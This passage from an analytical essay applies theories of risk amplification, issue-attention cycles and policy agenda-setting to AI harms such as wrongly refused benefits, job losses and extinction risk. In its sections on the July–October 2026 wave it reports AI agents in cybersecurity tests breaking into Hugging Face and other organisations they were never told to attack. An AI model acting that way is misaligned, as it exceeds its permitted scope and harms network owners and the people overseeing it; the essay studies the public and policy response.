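- Researchers could ask experts for their views publicly and then anonymously. If 80% called extinction a serious risk under their own names and only 50% did so in private, reputation would probably explain much of the gap.
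- A hundred articles that all rely on one letter contain little more evidence than the letter. If ten laboratories separately found that agents evaded their controls, each finding would add something.
- People who rely on evidence should change their minds roughly in proportion to it. People who are copying others may abandon a belief after one small surprise, while people who fear disapproval may publicly stick to it despite a lot of contrary evidence.

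These signs would show how much weight to give to the number of people who agree with a belief. They can't settle whether the belief is true, because they concern how it spread. A cascade can still produce the right answer, and in the example of the ten engineers it does so more often than not.

### Amplification and attenuation

News of a danger can also change as people pass it on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues in which the sense of risk grew as a message about a controversial subject passed along a chain of people. In their own experiment, Jagiello and Hills gave the first person in each chain balanced information. The messages became more negative the further they travelled, especially on subjects people dreaded. If AI takeover inspires dread, as Slovic's work suggests it should, a balanced article about it could turn into an alarming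 rumour after a few retellings.

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed an account that covers institutions as well as individuals. They compared the flow of information about risk to a stereo receiver, which strengthens some signals and weakens others. Their "amplification stations" include scientists, public agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station selects some of the information it receives, interprets it and passes on its own version.

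Kasperson and colleagues thought four features of the information about a risk could make the risk seem greater: how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols it brings to mind. Dispute is perhaps the least obvious of these. When experts argue in public, people may conclude that nobody understands the danger. An engineer who rebuts a prediction of AI catastrophe on television could therefore make viewers more afraid of AI, even if she wins the argument.

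Another idea, signal value, helps explain why a small accident can cause great alarm. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people think they understand trains. A minor accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more if people take it as a sign that nobody has the technology under control. Similarly, if an AI agent broke into a computer system and exposed a few unimportant files, people could be alarmed by what the next agent might do. This reaction isn't necessarily a mistake, since people may learn more about future dangers from the first accident with a new technology than from another accident with an old one.

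The effects can spread well beyond the people harmed. Kasperson and colleagues thought the radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident brought stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including that made by rival French producers, fell by more than 25%. Similarly, a company could lose customers because another company's AI agents broke into something, even if its own agents never had.

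Amplification can even increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although those two steps are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

Attenuation is the opposite process, in which people treat a serious risk as minor or do not notice it. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt, radon gas in homes and cancer-causing toxins in peanut butter. Kuran and Sunstein added collisions with deer. In 1996, American drivers hit deer about 500,000 times, and these accidents killed 100 people, but the media rarely covered them and many people thought of deer as harmless, like Bambi.

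The refused benefits could fade from view in a similar way without anyone trying to hide them. If one in ten of the 20,000 claimants complained, the agency would receive 2,000 complaints. Its staff might record one in 20 of these, or 100, as possible software faults. A manager who saw about two such complaints a week, from different offices, could easily attribute them to ordinary mistakes. Each person would have passed on only what seemed worth mentioning, so nobody would have seen the whole problem.

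People could not cope with daily life if they worried about every danger, so some attenuation is necessary, but it is hard to know when there has been too much. Kasperson and colleagues rejected a simple division between "true" risk and the risk that society perceives, partly because public reactions have real consequences. Critics who use their account to argue that the public exaggerates AI risk therefore need a separate measure of that risk.

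The account is also better at describing what happened than at predicting it. People can use it to explain either an outcry over a break-in, by saying that society amplified the risk, or the lack of one, by saying that society attenuated it. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged that they had a framework and not yet a full theory, and that it remained to be seen whether such a theory could predict how people respond to new risks.

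### Downs's cycle

Cascades and amplification explain growth better than decline. The economist Anthony Downs tried to explain both when Americans were becoming much more worried about pollution. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public perceptions of most domestic "crises" reflected changes in real conditions less than they reflected a regular cycle of rising interest and growing boredom. He called it the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

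1. The pre-problem stage: the problem exists, and some experts may be alarmed, but most people have not noticed it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a dramatic event makes people notice the problem, and they feel confident that society can solve it.
3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and that some of them would have to give something up.
4. Gradual decline: people become discouraged, frightened of thinking about the problem or simply bored, and a newer issue attracts them.
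5. The post-problem stage: the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though usually more than it did before people discovered it. Organisations set up to deal with it may carry on working.

Attention can fade in this cycle even if the problem doesn't get better. Interest in the refused benefits could fall in the fourth stage while the agency went on refusing 20,000 people a year.

Downs expected the cycle only for problems that met three conditions: a minority suffers from the problem far more than most people do; the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority; and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself.

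Wrongly refused benefits meet all three conditions. The refusals hurt a minority of people, the scoring system saves the agency money, and there is little new to report after the first few stories. So Downs's theory predicts that even a major scandal over the refusals would soon fade.

Job losses might hold attention for longer. If AI threatened most office jobs, the people affected would no longer be a small minority and would have a daily reason to think about it. The theory would predict a quicker decline if AI replaced only translators and illustrators.

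Break-ins by AI agents meet the first two conditions, because they directly harm few people and the companies that sell the agents profit from them. They don't meet the third as long as each break-in seems new or worse than the last. Existential risk is harder to classify. It threatens everyone equally, which should keep people interested, but nobody is suffering from it yet, so most people have nothing in their own lives to remind them of it.

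Downs expected interest in pollution to fall more slowly than interest in many other issues, partly because people could see it and it affected nearly everyone. Most AI harms are harder to see than a dirty river. Critics of Downs's issue-attention cycle object that it has too many stages, neglects the ways attention can last, and doesn't adequately explain how one issue affects another.

### Arenas with limited room

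Sixteen years later, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed an alternative centred on competition between issues. Their paper *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988) treats public attention as scarce and describes newspapers and other places of public debate as arenas, each with a limited "carrying capacity". Problems compete to enter an arena and then to stay there, which takes a steady supply of drama. In this model, a problem can fade because something else takes its place, even if people are not yet bored with it.

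In the model, attention can also grow, because the arenas are linked. A newspaper story about an AI break-in might lead to a committee hearing. The hearing gives reporters another story, which might persuade a campaign group to take up the issue. This growth resembles a cascade, but it stops when each arena runs out of room or something more dramatic comes along.

The blog post *Celebrity status* quotes Geels and Penna's summary of Hilgartner and Bosk, who thought that most problems stay on the margins, some get moderate attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and a few become celebrities that attract a great deal of attention. The refused benefits might stay in the middle group for years, without ever becoming a national scandal, if welfare lawyers kept bringing cases.

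The arenas model, like Zhu's zero-sum model, depends on attention being limited, but it applies to many places of debate, not only the public's list of problems. It also differs from Downs's model on when coverage will fall. If people get bored, as in Downs's model, coverage of AI should decline as the story gets older, even in a month with little other news. If issues compete for space, coverage should drop when a war or an election begins, and might recover afterwards.

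### AI incidents in the news

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a monitor that can be used to compare these theories with coverage of AI. It searches for reports of AI incidents, in which AI led to harm, and AI hazards, in which it plausibly could have. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

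The number of reported AI incidents has risen. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives an OECD monthly count of 435 at the start of 2026, with an average above 300 in recent months. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. That is about 30 a month, roughly a tenth of the OECD average, so these counts depend heavily on how each project finds and defines an incident.

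These increases don't look like the decline that Downs predicted, but they may not show growing alarm either. In a conference presentation, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents had increased but remained a stable share of all the AI-related news events it detected. For example, if AI events in the news tripled from 10,000 to 30,000 a month and incidents stayed at 1% of them, incidents would rise from 100 to 300. Readers would see more stories about AI causing harm, but also proportionally more about product launches and other AI news.

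The three patterns within the total are a better test. Themes that come and go are hard to explain with a single cycle of discovery and boredom. They fit the arenas model better, since a new event or a gap in other news could bring an old theme back. But Downs allowed for occasional revivals in his last stage, so these themes don't rule out his theory.

A declining theme looks more like Downs's fourth stage, but reporters haven't necessarily lost interest in it. Its share of stories can fall while the number of stories about it rises, as happened with refusals in the invented coverage.

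The AI Incident Database shows how coverage has moved from one kind of AI to another. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake videos have outnumbered those linked to all three combined. Hilgartner and Bosk expected new definitions of a problem to replace old ones as people competed for attention. AI coverage seems to have followed this pattern, with the dangers of AI staying in the news while the typical example changed from autonomous vehicles to deepfakes.

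But deepfakes also became more convincing and easier to make during the same years, so more people could use them to commit fraud. Reports of malicious use of AI, particularly for scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. This growth is evidence against a strong version of Downs's claim, in which attention has little to do with real conditions. However, reporters may also have been looking harder for such cases. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny.

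Reports of discrimination fell in 2025. Editors may have begun to treat biased algorithms as old news, but there may also have been fewer cases, or reporters may have moved on to stories about chatbots and mental health, which became more common. Simon Mylius, a researcher who helped classify the incidents, told Booth that some harms are less obvious in a single incident but add up to significant damage. The researchers used a language model to classify the incidents and had not fully validated its classifications.

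#### When the monitor is made of news

The OECD's data cannot show which explanation is right, because its monitor is built from news reports. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify which AI-related events are incidents or hazards, selecting around ten out of about 1,000 events a day. (The same page gives an average of 30 a day, but ten is closer to the monthly totals.) The OECD does not independently check whether the articles are accurate.

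Like the AI Incident Database, the monitor misses any harm that no newspaper covers. It can also count a long-running story more than once. It collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The software tries to group similar events, but a scandal that stayed in the news for two months could still add several incidents to the total. The count could therefore rise just because reporters spent longer on each case.

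The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, replacing older software with language models. It has been reclassifying earlier incidents by the new method, but until it finishes, differences between the data before and after that date could partly reflect the change in method.

### The wave of July to October 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

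Other disclosures soon followed. On July 30, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident involving Anthropic's models in September.

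On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for developers to coordinate the pace of AI progress. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

The early part of the wave fits Downs's cycle well. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations since April, but the public did not find out until the end of July. This resembles his pre-problem stage, when the harm exists but most people do not yet know about it. The attack on Hugging Face then provided the dramatic event that begins the second stage.

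The second stage should also include confidence that society can solve the problem, but there was less sign of that. Within two months, the head of a leading AI company was calling for a slower pace, which would obviously hurt companies competing to sell AI. People were therefore discussing the sacrifices a solution would require, which belongs to Downs's third stage, while new break-ins were still coming to light. Downs accepted that stages could vary in length, but he thought they almost always came in the same order. Here, the second and third seem to have overlapped.

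The arenas model, in which a problem needs fresh drama to hold public attention, helps explain why the story lasted. Between mid-July and late September, new disclosures, investigations and calls to slow down gave reporters something to cover at least every four weeks or so. The first disclosure may also have led to others, by prompting companies to check their old tests or making it harder for them to keep quiet, but the dates alone can't show that it did.

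The break-ins themselves did not result from a cascade. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, METR investigated the agents' behaviour, and Anthropic's cases involved different models. These sources are separate evidence that AI agents can break into networks that nobody told them to attack. They are weaker evidence that AI could escape human control for good, because the agents were being tested on their hacking ability and people were able to stop them.

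Copying could have played a larger part in the calls to slow down. After Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Counting these as three separate expert judgements might give them too much weight, because Altman and Musk spoke after hearing Amodei's view. But they may have held the same view for months and taken the essay as an occasion to say so.

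Some evidence suggests that the incidents had a lasting effect on people who work on AI policy. OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, which appears to date from December 2026, describes agents escaping their test environments as recent events that have intensified discussion of AI risk. This is an observation rather than a count of articles or searches, and policy specialists may follow AI long after other people have lost interest. Even during the wave, more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

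Weekly counts of news stories and internet searches from July to December would show when wider interest peaked and how far it fell. Researchers should measure the two separately, because newspapers may keep printing stories about AI agents after readers have stopped searching for the subject, and one frightening headline may lead to millions of searches without much further coverage.

The American midterm elections in November would be a useful test. If coverage of AI agents fell during the campaign and recovered soon after the vote, competition for space would be the better explanation. If coverage had been falling steadily since September and kept falling after the election, Downs's boredom would fit better. Researchers would have to allow for any new break-ins in the same weeks, and for candidates who made AI part of their campaigns.

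Coverage of AI agents could fall without the agents becoming safer. Kasperson and colleagues' comparison of train crashes with reactor accidents suggests that people react less to accidents that seem familiar. If break-ins became routine, newspapers might run 30 stories about the first and two about the fiftieth, even if the fiftieth did more damage.

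## How public attention becomes government action, or does not

Governments may do nothing about a danger even when voters rank it among their top concerns. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas. Media research is less helpful here because, as *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) observed, it mostly covers the public's agenda and effects on individuals. Political scientists study policymakers' agendas and whole political systems, and some of their best-known theories make predictions about AI.

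### Problems, policies and politics

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams of activity that run largely separately:

- Problems: the issues competing for officials' attention. Statistics, disasters and reviews of existing programmes can all draw attention to one.
- Policies: the solutions that officials, academics and campaigners have worked out, sometimes years before anyone asks for them.
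- Politics: which party is in power, what interest groups want, and what officials think the public's mood is.

An issue moves forward when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". Policy entrepreneurs help bring the streams together. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe them as people who invest considerable time, energy and resources in changing the agenda. For example, someone who had spent three years drafting a licensing law for AI agents could present it as the answer to a break-in on the day the news came out.

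As a rough model, the three conditions multiply:

chance of a new law = chance of attention × chance that a bill is ready × chance of enough votes

Suppose there is a 60% chance that break-ins by AI agents get lawmakers' attention this year, a 30% chance that someone has a workable bill, and a 20% chance that enough lawmakers would vote for it. If these are independent, the chance of a new law is 3.6%. Making attention certain would raise it to only 6%, while making a workable bill certain would raise it to 12%. A break-in might also win votes or prompt someone to draft a bill, so attention could matter more than this calculation suggests.

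Kingdon's theory therefore predicts that a publicised AI incident will lead to a law mainly where somebody has already drafted a bill. Elsewhere, it should lead to hearings, speeches and promises.

In the spring of 2026, voters gave Congress little reason to hurry on AI. In April, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterm elections. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and only 6% chose AI or data centres, with little difference between the parties. The staff seem to have been right, since voters also ranked AI far below the cost of living in polls. But the survey took place before the summer's break-ins, and staff could think AI dangerous without expecting it to decide many votes.

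### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why a policy can stay much the same for decades and then change within months, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium. When few people are paying attention, a small group of specialists, officials and companies manages the subject with little interference. According to lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, growing attention disturbs this arrangement, and negative attention changes the "policy image", or how people understand the policy. If legislators came to see AI as a danger rather than a source of growth, many who had left the subject to a technology committee would want a say.

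The theory predicts that governments will not respond to AI incidents in proportion to their number. Suppose each break-in adds one unit of pressure and lawmakers act only when the total reaches ten. The first nine break-ins change nothing, and the tenth leads to a major law. A researcher who compared policy before and after each incident would credit only the tenth, although all ten contributed equally. And if half the pressure faded between incidents, the total would never reach two, so lawmakers would never act.

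The American record before 2026 looks like the stable part of the pattern. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the Congress of 2019 to 2021 mentioned AI more than three times as often as the previous one, and 173 pieces of legislation dealt with AI or mentioned it. Yet the United States still has no federal framework for regulating AI, according to Yu and Hutson's *Visible to the Court* (2026).

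This is weak support for the theory, because almost any single case fits it. Researchers can interpret inaction by Congress as stability and a new law as the sudden change. They can test the theory better across many policies. If it is right, they should find many tiny changes, a few very large ones, and fewer moderate ones than they would otherwise expect.

### Which harms can produce a focusing event

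A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely known event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives Thomas Birkland's stricter definition of a *potential* focusing event. Such an event is sudden and relatively rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and that harm is or could be concentrated in a particular place or community. Birkland added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

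The table applies four of these conditions to AI harms.

| Harm | Sudden | Rare | Concentrated | Officials and public learn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by AI agents | Yes | So far | Yes, on the owners and users of a network | Yes, if someone discloses the break-in |
| Wrongly refused benefits | No | No | On claimants, who may live far apart | Only if someone exposes the whole pattern |
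| Lost jobs | Only in a mass layoff | No | Sometimes, in one town or occupation | Usually not, because evidence builds up slowly |
| Fraud using AI | Yes, for each victim | No | Usually not | Only for an unusually large or strange case |
| Human extinction | Possibly | It has never happened | No | There is no event to learn about |

Existential risk is more likely to produce a focusing event than its row in the table suggests, because Birkland's definition includes events that reveal the possibility of future harm. A break-in that did little damage could draw attention to the danger of losing control of AI. A single wrong refusal of benefits would not draw attention in the same way, because it looks like an ordinary mistake.

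Even a real focusing event may not change policy. DeLeo and colleagues contrast the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which get a lot of attention but seldom lead to new policy. On highly divisive subjects, campaigners on each side flood the debate with their own account of the problem to crowd out their opponents'. AI does not yet divide the parties as guns do, so a serious AI incident might have an effect more like the oil spill's.

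DeLeo and colleagues also cite research showing that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after one-off events, and that they close fairly quickly. This suggests that the several break-ins disclosed between July and September 2026 would affect policy more than a single larger one, provided that lawmakers acted while people were still interested.

Harms without a focusing event can come to officials' attention through indicators, which are statistics that track a problem. This often happens in public health, as cases of a disease accumulate. In the 2009 swine flu and 2014 Ebola epidemics, case numbers rose so fast that they affected the agenda much as a sudden disaster would. COVID-19 didn't fit Birkland's definition either, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one area and experts had expected a pandemic. It still had a profound effect on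 the news and on Congress. If a benefits agency had to publish how many refusals it later reversed, a rise from 200 a month to 3,000 could alarm legislators without any dramatic case. Like tribunal records, though, this figure would leave out mistakes that nobody had challenged.

### When officials and companies shape the news

Agenda building is the process by which officials, companies and campaigners influence which issues get attention. It often reverses the usual sequence, in which public attention leads to government action.

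*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that ten of the 16 participants in the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 represented the technology industry. Anyone who learned about AI from these hearings therefore heard mostly from people whose companies were building or selling it. The paper also found that senators largely accepted the industry representatives' claims that AI could bring tremendous benefits. This doesn't show that the testimony persuaded the senators, who may have believed in the benefits already.

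Research on subjects other than AI suggests that officials have limited influence on public attention. *Mutual Influences in Economic Agendas* (2024), which covers the United States from 1978 to 2018, found that the media and the public affected how prominent economic concerns were on the political agenda, but that the political agenda had no overall effect on how prominent those concerns were in the media or among the public. *Second level agenda setting effects of news media* found that policy announcements had only a small effect, compared with news coverage, on which aspects of an issue people discussed on social media.

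These results may understate officials' influence when the issue is AI, because people can judge the economy for themselves but depend on the company or a government tester to learn what an unreleased AI model can do. When a company warns that its own model is dangerous, the warning can be accurate and also frame the issue in a way that suits the company.

Researchers need to follow the government, news and public agendas over the same period to see which one leads. *The Interplay of Agenda Building and Agenda Setting* (2026) uses government briefings and news from 2023 alongside surveys of the public's priorities. A similar study of AI could show whether official statements about rogue agents came before or after the issue gained news coverage and became a higher public priority. Such work is becoming easier. According to poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of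 AI* (2026), a review by Frank Baumgartner, Shaun Bevan and Miklós Sebők of more than 50 years of research that built on the Chapel Hill study highlights how automated classification lets researchers take on larger projects.

But surveys are not a fully independent measure of the public agenda. Zhang, Witko and Enns (2026) argue in *Issue Attention in Public Opinion Polls* that pollsters concentrate on issues that already have the attention of Congress, the media or the public. If a Senate hearing on AI agents leads pollsters to ask about them, the resulting headlines about public alarm may partly reflect the hearing. Lemor points out in *The Death of Policy Process Theories?* that theories such as Kingdon's assume that people produce political information and that it reflects authentic public opinion. A legislator who receives 5,000 emails about break-ins may no longer be able to tell how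 many people care, because AI could have written them.

### Illinois acted before the break-ins

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois AI law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began, although the law could easily be mistaken for a response to the summer's incidents. It requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report dangerous incidents and undergo an independent audit every year.

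Earlier drafting in other states best explains the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which governors had signed in late 2025. In Kingdon's terms, Illinois had a ready solution, policy entrepreneurs and favourable politics. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the campaign group Secure AI was one of the advocates who helped shape the bill, that the state House passed it unanimously, and that only five senators voted against it.

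Lobbying probably helped. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could lead the way towards common rules. The large developers wanted a federal framework and feared a patchwork of state laws, so a law similar to those of the other two states suited them better than an entirely new one. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected in May to the compulsory audits, but the final law still requires them.

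The sponsors also used earlier events to argue for the bill. Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the House, cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public. Anthropic's warning thus became an argument for a law that the company supported. Didech's examples may have won some votes, but the bill's text came largely from other states.

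There is less evidence of public pressure, since AI ranked low among American voters' priorities, though Illinois voters may have cared more than most. The state has signed the law, but it is not yet in effect. Morrison Foerster says it takes effect on January 1, 2027, while Dougherty says it does so a year later.

### The official responses of September 2026

In September, lawmakers and diplomats had the break-ins in front of them, but that doesn't mean the break-ins caused what they did.

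California's AI bills of that month are the weakest candidates for a response to the break-ins. The state's lawmakers normally have to introduce bills by February, and the governor signs or vetoes many of them in September, so the timing reflects the legislative calendar. But lawmakers can still rewrite a bill late in the session, so researchers could look for an effect by checking whether each bill's final text has sections on AI agents that were not there in early July.

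The voluntary White House accord may be a better example of public attention leading to government action. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on September 29, according to the Associated Press, after more than two months of disclosures about agents breaking into networks. The incidents plausibly explain why the White House and the companies acted then, but not why the accord was voluntary. The companies had an obvious reason to prefer promises to penalties, and Trump may have preferred them even without lobbying. Public pressure could also have contributed to the accord, because the midterm elections were five weeks away and most adults disapproved of his handling of AI, even if few would have named it as their main concern.

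All three theories can explain the accord, so it provides little evidence for choosing between them. In Kingdon's theory, it was a solution that needed no votes in Congress. In Birkland's, several incidents had accumulated and a policy window had opened. Baumgartner and Jones would probably class it as a small change, because it left the companies largely in charge of their own conduct. If Congress passed a binding law on AI agents in the following year, Baumgartner and Jones's theory would gain some support.

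Diplomacy probably explains more of the US agreement with China to hold AI talks. The United States announced the talks and a channel for AI incidents on September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Axios. Governments usually spend months preparing for such meetings, and these two also had trade and military matters to discuss. The break-ins may have helped put AI incidents on the agenda of a summit that would have taken place anyway. Records of the preparations could show when the subject first came up.

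### What federal documents deal with

Counts of official documents give a broader picture than a few famous decisions. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 684 federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. A language model checked each document for 24 types of risk and rated how fully it dealt with them. The last column shows, among the documents that mention a risk, the share that also set out detailed measures against it.

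| Type of harm | Documents mentioning it | Share of all documents | Detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Unreliable or inadequate AI | 261 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
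| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 19.4% |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1.3% | 11.1% |

These documents offer little support for the complaint that science-fiction dangers have displaced present harms. More than twice as many mentioned discrimination as mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, and those that mentioned discrimination were more likely to propose detailed measures. However, another 123 documents mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, and some of those may also have been about catastrophe.

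Job loss is a clearer case of official neglect. Most adults worry about permanent job losses, but inequality and worse jobs together appeared in only one in 19 federal documents. Hung and colleagues suggest that such subjects get little coverage because they involve disputes about values and about who gains and loses. That explanation fits Kingdon's politics stream better than it fits a lack of public concern.

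The figure for interacting agents was low, yet hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face a few months later. Few officials had drafted anything on the subject that they could have used in July. Federal documents on cyberattacks were more common and might have provided a starting point.

These figures are a limited measure of government action. The sample includes proposals as well as enacted laws, so a bill that never passed counts the same as a statute. It also leaves out most general laws, such as ordinary discrimination law, that apply to AI without mentioning it. And the researchers chose the language model after comparing several with human reviewers on only six documents.

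### Courts and expert bodies

One argument against the importance of public attention is that governments deal with many harms without it. A regulator can inspect a scoring system that no news outlet has covered, and a judge has to consider a properly filed case whether or not anyone has read about it. On divisive subjects, a lack of attention may even help, because politicians have less reason to take sides.

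Some of the federal documents support this reply. Public administration, the sector that would include many benefits agencies, appeared in 392 of the 684, and 269 of those had detailed measures for it. Experts rated finance and health care as much more vulnerable to AI risks than the documents' coverage would suggest, but as Hung and colleagues point out, both already face heavy general regulation. Their regulators may be able to deal with some AI harms under existing powers.

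In a case similar to that of the refused benefits, claimants sued over Michigan's MiDAS system, which automatically flagged unemployment claims as possibly fraudulent, alleging violations of due process and civil rights. A class action lets many people bring such a case together, which matters when each person's loss is too small to justify paying a lawyer. The 20,000 claimants who were refused benefits could also bring a class action if they learned that they shared a problem.

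Such cases seem uncommon, though. Yu and Hutson reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI, the latest from April 2026. Only 22 mainly concerned discrimination and fairness, compared with 135 on intellectual property and 217 on the use of AI in legal proceedings, such as filings that lawyers or litigants had written with it. They did not find a significant number about lost jobs. Their search required the words "artificial intelligence" near the start of the opinion, so it could have missed benefits cases where the judge referred only to an algorithm or a computer program. It also left out state courts and cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion.

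Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes depend more on which harms existing laws cover than on where AI has done harm. An artist whose work a company copied can invoke copyright law, but a translator who loses her clients to a cheaper machine may have no legal claim. Only a legislature can extend the law to a harm it does not cover, and legislators have to notice the harm first.

Regulators also depend partly on public attention. Legislators decide what an agency may inspect and how many inspectors it can afford, and an agency that few voters have heard of is easier to cut. When the public isn't watching, almost all the comments on a rule may come from companies with a direct interest in it. An expert body could find the fault in the scoring system without public attention, but it would need legal access to the agency's records and enough staff time to check them.
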